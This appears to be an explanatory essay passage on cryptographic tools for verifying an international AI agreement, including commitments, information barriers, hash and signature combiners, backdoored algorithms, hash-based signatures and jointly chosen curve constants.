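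The state can build these commitments from a hash function and random numbers, as it would for a training record. Without the random numbers, the locations would be easy to guess. North Korea covers about 120,000 square kilometres, or 12 million squares with sides of 100 metres. An ordinary computer could hash every square in seconds and find the ones on the list.

No treaty has used the escrow. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, a 2025 proposal, would use cryptographic commitments to track individual warheads.

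### Equipment that both sides can examine

Cryptographic commitments can't show that an object is a warhead. Inspectors can measure its radiation, but the detailed measurements would reveal secrets of its design. Engineers have therefore built information barriers, devices that take the measurements and show only whether the object passed. The host worries that such a device could leak secrets, and the inspectors worry that someone has rigged it to pass a fake.

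One remedy is to build the device together. Britain and Norway began such a project in 2007, although they are allies. In a case closer to the AI problem, Russian weapons scientists at Sarov worked with American laboratories to build a measuring system, which they demonstrated to the Americans in 2009. The two sides can also make several identical copies and let the inspectors choose at random which one to use and which to take apart.

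A processor is much harder to examine than a metal box. In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser got around this by building an information barrier with a 6502, a processor from 1975 that powered the Apple II home computer. Nobody in 1975 could have known that people would use it to inspect warheads, so a trapdoor made for that purpose is very unlikely. The chip is also simple enough to check, with only about 3,500 transistors, and hobbyists have mapped its circuits from photographs. Kütt and Glaser's prototype compares an object's gamma radiation with a stored reference.

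### What carries over to AI

The escrow would work almost unchanged in an AI agreement. A state could commit to a complete list of its data centres and AI chips before it was willing to say where they were, then open the list region by region. Simmons's rule that the host may read every message before it leaves would also suit an AI agreement, because reports from chips and monitors can be short.

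The inspected state would still need to worry about subliminal channels. A couple of hundred bits per signature is about 25 bytes. If 100,000 chips each signed a report every ten days, the rate in Shavit's example, they could leak about 250 kilobytes a day. Stealing a one-terabyte model at that rate would take around 11,000 years. But a 256-bit encryption key would fit into two signatures, and someone who had recorded the data centre's encrypted traffic could do a great deal of damage with that key.

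Old processors are far too slow to check AI training directly. The 6502 in the Apple II ran at about one million clock cycles per second. Even if it could hash one byte per cycle, which it can't, hashing a terabyte would take 12 days. An old chip could still do small jobs, such as helping the two sides choose which pieces of a record to open. But repeating the training requires a modern chip such as Nvidia's H100, which has 80 billion transistors, about 23 million times as many as the 6502. Inspectors who took one apart would learn very little about whether the others worked as claimed.

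Secrecy is also more complicated in AI. A government negotiating over warheads generally owns them and can decide what to reveal, but private companies own many of the most advanced AI models, and other companies design the chips. Nvidia, for example, would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors examining its chips with microscopes and circuit diagrams. The companies also have to protect their secrets from competitors at home, so they might oppose an inspection that both governments had accepted.

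AI training differs from nuclear testing mainly in how little evidence it leaves outside the building. An underground explosion shakes the ground in other countries, where the host can't stop instruments from recording it. Satellites may show that a data centre is using a lot of power, but not what it is computing. To learn that, the inspecting state depends on devices inside a building that the host controls. If someone forged the devices' signatures, there might be no other station's data to check them against, so the signature algorithm would matter more than it does for the test-ban network.

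## How can two states combine algorithms so that neither must trust the other's?

Two states that distrust each other's algorithms can use both at once in a combiner, a construction that stays secure if at least one of its algorithms is sound. The states don't have to agree on which one that is. Pietrzak (2007), in *Robust Combiners*, compares this to securing a bicycle with a cable lock and a U-lock, because thieves usually carry a tool for one lock but rarely for both.

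### Joining two fingerprints

Dodis, Ferguson and colleagues, in *Random Oracle Combiners*, imagine a software company that trusts one hash function and a customer whose country requires another. The simplest solution is to compute both fingerprints and write one after the other:

C(M) = H₁(M) ‖ H₂(M)

Two messages have the same joined fingerprint only if both halves match, so anyone who finds a collision for C has found one for H₁ and one for H₂. If H₁ is China's SM3 and H₂ is SHA-3, which European cryptographers designed and NIST selected in 2012 after an open contest, each state can rely on the function it prefers, even if the other is insecure.

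In 2004 Joux's *Multicollisions in Iterated Hash Functions. Application to Cascaded Constructions* showed that finding a collision in two joined 256-bit fingerprints can take far fewer steps than the 2²⁵⁶ or so expected for 512 bits. The attack needs one function, F, that reads the message block by block and keeps a running value no longer than its fingerprint, as SM3 does, but it works even if the other function, G, is perfect.

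1. The attacker finds two first blocks that lead F to the same running value. This takes about 2¹²⁸ steps.
2. Starting from that value, the attacker finds two second blocks that collide again, and continues until there are 128 pairs. The total so far is 128 × 2¹²⁸ = 2¹³⁵ steps.
3. Picking one block from each pair gives 2¹²⁸ different messages, all with the same fingerprint under F.
4. Among that many messages, two will probably have the same fingerprint under G as well.

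The attack takes about 2¹³⁵ steps. Adding a third function of the same kind raises this only to about 2¹⁴⁴. Joux advises assuming that a joined hash is only as strong as its strongest part. That is enough for rival states, since they want protection against a bad algorithm and 2¹²⁸ steps are already infeasible.

Dinur later showed, in *New Attacks on the Concatenation and XOR Hash Combiners*, how to find a second message with the same joined fingerprint as a given one in fewer steps than it should take against a single ideal function. For 256-bit functions, the attack works only if the given message has at least 2⁷³ blocks, or about 600 billion terabytes.

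Combining the two fingerprints with exclusive-or saves space but is dangerous. If a hostile designer made H₂ a copy of H₁, every message would have the fingerprint 0. Even if both functions are honestly designed, the result can be weaker than either. Dinur's method finds a preimage for the exclusive-or of two well-known 512-bit functions in about 2⁴⁴⁰ steps, compared with 2⁵¹² for an ideal function.

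Dodis and colleagues instead proposed H₁(M, Z₁) ⊕ H₂(M, Z₂), where Z₁ and Z₂ are public random values, called salts, that the parties pick after both functions are final, so that a designer can't prepare for them. In *Random Oracle Combiners*, Dodis, Goldin and Hall (2025) proved that a version for hash functions that work block by block is secure if one of the two is built from an ideal component. But each salt has to be longer than the message, so a one-terabyte file would need two salts of more than a terabyte each. The states could avoid this by applying the construction to the file's 512-bit joined fingerprint. Doing so needs salts of only about 640 bits and gives a 256-bit result.

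### Signatures, ciphers and keys

A device signs each message with both states' algorithms, and the recipient's software accepts the message only if both signatures are valid, so a forger has to forge both. If the software accepted a message with only one valid signature, a forger could attack the weaker scheme. *Folklore, Practice and Theory of Robust Combiners* (Herzberg, 2002) shows that requiring both works for signatures and for authentication codes. However, a chip that signs with both SM2 and ECDSA has two subliminal channels instead of one.

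Two ciphers can form a cascade. For example, the sender can encrypt a message with AES and then encrypt the result with SM4. Anyone who could read such messages could also read messages encrypted with AES alone, by adding the SM4 layer themselves under a key of their own, and a similar argument works for SM4. The two keys must be independent, because if both layers used the same key, a hostile designer could supply a cipher that secretly did nothing but undo the other one.

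Herzberg found that a cascade loses its guarantee if the attacker can alter messages and get the recipient to decrypt them. For example, a bad outer cipher might ignore part of its input. The attacker could change that part and have the recipient decrypt the altered message, which would still yield the original text. The states can close this gap by adding authentication codes from both sides' algorithms and rejecting any message that fails either check.

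The two sides can agree on a secret key by running both key exchanges and combining the resulting keys by exclusive-or. An eavesdropper who knows only one of the keys learns nothing about the result. Harnik, Kilian and colleagues describe this construction in *On Robust Combiners for Oblivious Transfer and Other Primitives* (2005). Practical versions also hash the exchanged messages into the combined key, in case someone tampers with them. Tongsuo's combination of SM2's curve with ML-KEM is a hybrid of this type.

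Some cryptographic tasks have no combiner of the usual kind. One is oblivious transfer, a building block for joint computations on private data, in which a sender offers two secrets and the receiver learns one of them without revealing which. Without any cryptography, we can build a scheme that protects only the receiver (the sender hands over both secrets) and another that protects only the sender (the receiver openly asks for one). Harnik and colleagues proved that a combiner of the usual kind would have to turn these two insecure schemes into a secure one, which is impossible. They also found a combiner for three schemes that works if at least two are secure.

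### A joined commitment can leak

A commitment has to be binding, which protects the inspecting state, and hiding, which protects the inspected state. If the inspected state commits to the same data m with two algorithms and publishes both results, it can't later open them to something else unless both algorithms fail. But if either commitment reveals something about m, the other can't keep it secret. Joined commitments therefore let the inspecting state rely on its own algorithm, while the inspected state has to trust both.

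The inspected state can split its secret m between the two algorithms. It picks a random string s of the same length as m, then commits to s with one algorithm and to m ⊕ s with the other. Each part looks random on its own, so m stays hidden if either algorithm hides its part. But if the state can open either commitment to a different string, it can change m, so both algorithms must be binding.

Herzberg combined the two methods. With SHA-3, SM3 and Streebog, it works like this:

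1. The state forms the three possible pairs of algorithms.
2. For each pair, it splits m with a fresh random string and commits to the two parts.
3. It publishes all six commitments. When it opens them, the inspectors check that all three pairs give the same m.

If Streebog is bad and the other two are sound, every pair contains at least one sound algorithm, so all three pairs hide m. The pair of SHA-3 and SM3 is also binding, and since all pairs have to agree, the state can't change its answer. This scheme requires six commitments and the stronger assumption that two of the three algorithms are sound, so it gives no assurance to an American official who distrusts both SM3 and Streebog. Harnik and colleagues point out that a combiner needing only one sound algorithm out of two exists but is extremely inefficient, and in 2007 Pietrzak still listed a practical one as an open problem.

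The problem becomes much easier if hiding doesn't depend on the algorithms. Shai Halevi and Silvio Micali published a practical way to do this in 1996. To commit to a short string d, a state picks a longer random string x and a random bit matrix A. It publishes A, the hash of x, and d ⊕ (A·x). To open the commitment, it reveals x.

A 256-bit hash can't reveal more than 256 bits of information about x, even if an enemy designed the hash function. If x is long enough, so much of it remains unknown that A·x is an almost perfectly random mask for d. The state could open the commitment to a different string only if it found another x with the same hash, which is a collision. It can therefore publish the hashes of x under several functions, and the commitment is binding if any one of them resists collisions.

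| Construction | Binding if | Hiding if |
|---|---|---|
| Committing to m with both algorithms | either is sound | both are sound |
| Splitting m between them | both are sound | either is sound |
| Three pairs from three algorithms | any two are sound | any two are sound |
| Halevi and Micali's scheme with several hashes | any one is sound | always, given good random numbers |

### Three hashes for one weight file

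Suppose a state wants to commit to a one-terabyte file of model weights in a way that American, Chinese and Russian officials would all accept. It can use SHA-3, SM3 and Streebog, each with a 256-bit fingerprint:

1. The state cuts the file into 1,000 pieces of one gigabyte.
2. It hashes each piece, together with its number, with all three functions. The joined fingerprint takes 96 bytes.
3. It commits to each joined fingerprint with Halevi and Micali's scheme. The random string x needs 1,792 bits, or 224 bytes: 768 bits that the three hashes of x might reveal, 768 for the mask, and 256 as a safety margin. One matrix A of about 172 kilobytes can serve all the pieces.
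4. It builds a hash tree over the 1,000 commitments, using the joined hash at every step. The root takes 96 bytes.

To open a piece, the state supplies the piece, its string x and ten neighbouring hashes. The string and hashes total 1,184 bytes, compared with 352 for an ordinary tree that uses one hash function. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power would learn practically nothing about the unopened pieces.

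If only one of the three functions is sound, finding a collision takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. If all three are sound, Joux's attack helps less than usual because it needs collisions in a function's running value, which has 256 bits in SM3 but 512 in Streebog. SHA-3 is also better protected than SM3. Its internal state is 200 bytes, and CryptoHives' *Cryptography Benchmarks* gives a block size of 136 bytes for the corresponding version of Keccak, the design behind SHA-3. An attacker can't directly set the remaining 64 bytes, or 512 bits. SM3 therefore adds almost no extra strength, but finding a simultaneous collision in the other two still takes about 2²⁵⁶ steps by this method.

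Speed is not a serious obstacle. eBASH, a public benchmarking project, measured 7.45 processor cycles per byte for 224-bit SHA-3 on one machine and 7.70 for SHA-256. 256-bit SHA-3 uses slightly smaller blocks, so it should take about 7.9. SM3 has as many steps per block as SHA-256 and does more in each, so 7.70 is an optimistic estimate for it. Streebog is slower. Tests published with *asm streebog*, an open-source implementation, show about 84 "Mbps" (presumably megabytes per second) on an old laptop processor.

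| Function | Time for one terabyte on one processor core |
|---|---|
| SHA-3 | 44 minutes at 3 GHz |
| SM3 | at least 43 minutes at 3 GHz |
| Streebog | 3.3 hours on the laptop |

The total is just under five hours. Since the pieces are separate, 100 cores could do the job in about three minutes if the disks are fast enough.

### What if both algorithms have trapdoors?

An ordinary combiner guarantees no security if every algorithm in it is insecure. Bauer, Farshim and Mazaheri (2018), in *Combiners for Backdoored Random Oracles*, found that some security can remain even when two designers have each planted a trapdoor and the attacker can use both.

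Suppose the attacker wants an input that gives a particular joined fingerprint. One trapdoor can find inputs that give the correct first half and the other can find inputs that give the correct second half, but the attacker needs an input that gives both. With 600-bit inputs and two 256-bit fingerprints, about 2³⁴⁴ inputs give each correct half, but only one in 2²⁵⁶ of those also gives the other half correctly. Bauer and colleagues proved that finding such an input requires a very large number of queries to the two trapdoors, because each trapdoor works on only one of the functions.

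The result assumes that the two functions are independent and behave randomly apart from their trapdoors. Bauer and colleagues conjectured, but could not prove, that joined hashes also resist collisions in this situation. Still, if Russia and China had each put a trapdoor into their own hash function, someone who knew both secrets would not automatically be able to reverse the joined hash.

### Signatures built only on hash functions

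States can also reduce the number of assumptions they rely on. Digital signatures don't need elliptic curves or lattices, for example, because a hash function is enough. Leslie Lamport described the basic method in the 1970s:

1. The signer creates two random 32-byte values for each of the 256 bits of a fingerprint, one for the case that the bit is 0 and one for the case that it is 1.
2. The signer publishes the hashes of all 512 values. This is the public key, and it takes 16 kilobytes.
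3. To sign a message, the signer hashes it and reveals one value for each bit of the fingerprint. The signature takes 8 kilobytes.
4. The recipient hashes the revealed values and compares them with the public key.

A forger would have to find an input that matches a hash whose secret value the signer hasn't revealed, or find another message with the same fingerprint. Each key can safely sign only one message, because a second signature would reveal both secret values for about half of the bits, and a forger could combine them to sign a different message. To sign many messages, the signer puts the hashes of many one-time keys into a tree and publishes its root. A device that loses track of which keys it has used after a power cut could reuse one. NIST's SLH-DSA avoids this danger by using a very large tree, but its signatures are about 8 to 50 kilobytes long, compared with 64 bytes for SM2.

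That is a small drawback for chip software, which a designer signs perhaps a few times a year and which has to stay secure for the life of the chip. Lamport's method also nearly eliminates the subliminal channel. If the device has to use its keys in a fixed order, it can produce only one valid signature for each message, unless it can find collisions. It could still hide information in the random values, but only information that it had when it published the key.

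Two states that disagree about hash functions could require two hash-based signatures, perhaps one from SLH-DSA with SHA-2 and one from Russia's Hypericum with Streebog. They shouldn't simply use a joined hash in one scheme, because if Streebog leaked its input, the public key would reveal the secret values, just as a joined commitment can leak. Brandstetter (2021) studies how to protect hash-based signatures against hash functions with backdoors.

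### Methods that need no computational assumption

Some tasks don't need an unproven assumption about what computers can do. If two parties share a list of random bits as long as their message, they can combine the message with the list by exclusive-or, and nobody without the list can learn anything but the message's length. They can use each bit only once. To create the list, the two states could each fill a one-terabyte disk with random numbers, then combine the disks by exclusive-or. The result is random if either disk is. If 100,000 chips each sent a one-kilobyte report every day, the combined disk would last about 27 years.

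The parties can also authenticate a message this way. They treat the message as a number m smaller than the prime p = 2¹²⁷ − 1 and attach the code a·m + b modulo p, where a and b are secret random numbers that they share and use for only one message. Someone who sees m and its code has one equation with two unknowns, so every possible code for a different message is equally likely. A forger's chance of guessing the right one is about 1 in 2¹²⁷, however fast their computer is.

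These methods suit a permanent link between a monitor and the inspecting state. But both sides must transport and guard the random numbers, and anyone who copies the disk can read everything. The codes also have the weakness that Simmons faced in 1972. Anyone who can check a code can also forge one, so a code can't serve as proof to a third party.

### Choosing constants together

Some algorithms need constants that no mathematical principle determines, such as the coefficient b of an elliptic curve. In *How to manipulate curve standards*, Bernstein, Chou and colleagues analysed how hard it would be for a saboteur to get a weak curve into a standard if only the saboteur knew of the weakness. They found that the difficulty depends heavily on which explanations for the constants the public will accept.

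Several standards call curves with a published seed "verifiably random". On its website, the BADA55 Research Team objects that anyone who checks such a curve only checks a hash computation. The check would succeed even if the seed was not random. To demonstrate this, the team tried seeds until it had curves whose coefficients began with the hexadecimal digits BADA55.

Taking the seed from a famous number such as π doesn't solve the problem either. The designer can still choose between π and e, and can choose the starting digit, the hash function, and so on. Ten such decisions with four reasonable options each give 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations, none of which would look suspicious. A saboteur who knew of a weakness affecting one curve in a million could try every combination and publish one that produced a weak curve.

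A good procedure also helps only if somebody checks that the designers followed it. In the 2005 Brainpool standard, a German-led alternative to the American curves, the designers promised data that would let anyone verify how the curves were generated. The BADA55 Research Team found that none of the Brainpool curves below 512 bits came from the procedure in the standard.

Rival states can do better if both contribute randomness. They first agree on a complete procedure for turning a seed into a curve, including the prime, the security tests and what to do when a curve fails one. They generate the seed together only after that, the same way they would choose which pieces of a training record to open. Anyone can then recompute the curve from the seed.

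Either side can still refuse to reveal its number, but each refusal is public and gives it only one more try, whereas a designer working alone can test any number of seeds in private. Joint randomness protects much less against a common weakness, since a weakness that affects one curve in four would probably turn up within a few tries. It does not protect against a method that breaks every curve.

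The same procedure could supply the salts for Dodis and colleagues' combiner, because the salts must stay unknown to both sides until the hash functions are final. Replacing the constants inside a hash function or cipher would be riskier, because outsiders have studied the version with the old ones.

### Objections

Combiners make systems more complicated, and the 556 findings on China's NGCC candidates show how easily cryptographers make mistakes in code. A bug in one algorithm usually doesn't make a combiner insecure, and Harnik and colleagues suggest combining several versions of a program in the hope that at least one is correct. The bigger danger is that a bug causes a false alarm. If one side's Streebog program mishandled files of a certain length, a genuine record would fail inspection and look like cheating. The states could agree to accept a record when two of its three fingerprints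 match, but then a cheat would have to break only two functions. It would be safer to test the programs on many files beforehand and agree on how to investigate a mismatch.

Domestic rules are another obstacle, because China's restrictions on algorithms in critical infrastructure might apply to a data centre. Unlike the salted exclusive-or, a joined fingerprint contains an ordinary SM3 fingerprint, which a Chinese laboratory can check with approved equipment while treating the rest as extra data. Regulators might still object to the foreign part, so an agreement would probably need an explicit exemption.

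Similar attacks can also break both algorithms. Harnik and colleagues mention that the web protocol TLS once combined the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1 in case one failed. Both have the same type of design, and cryptographers used related methods to find collisions for both. A Russian-Chinese key exchange that combined Forsythia and SIAKE would have used an algorithm from each country, but the 2022 attack on isogenies would have broken both. Requiring SM2, ECDSA and Russian signatures on the same message would give little protection against a general attack on elliptic curves.

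The states should therefore choose algorithms that differ in mathematics as well as nationality. SHA-3, SM3 and Streebog are a reasonable set, because they scramble data in quite different ways. SHA-256 would be faster than SHA-3 on many processors. In CryptoHives' *Windows X64 AMD Ryzen 5 7600X Hash Benchmarks*, built-in instructions make SHA-256 about 4.5 times as fast. But SHA-256 is a close relative of SM3, so one new attack might work on both.

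No combiner can protect against compromised hardware. A chip that copies the weights before hashing them can leak them no matter how many hash functions it uses, and a predictable random-number generator undermines even an unconditionally hiding commitment. If one device holds both signing keys, a single theft can expose both. The states can reduce these risks by using separate devices from different suppliers, as Simmons proposed, and each can recompute hashes on its own machines. But if a single chip takes the measurement and sends false data to all the signing devices, they will produce valid signatures on false data.
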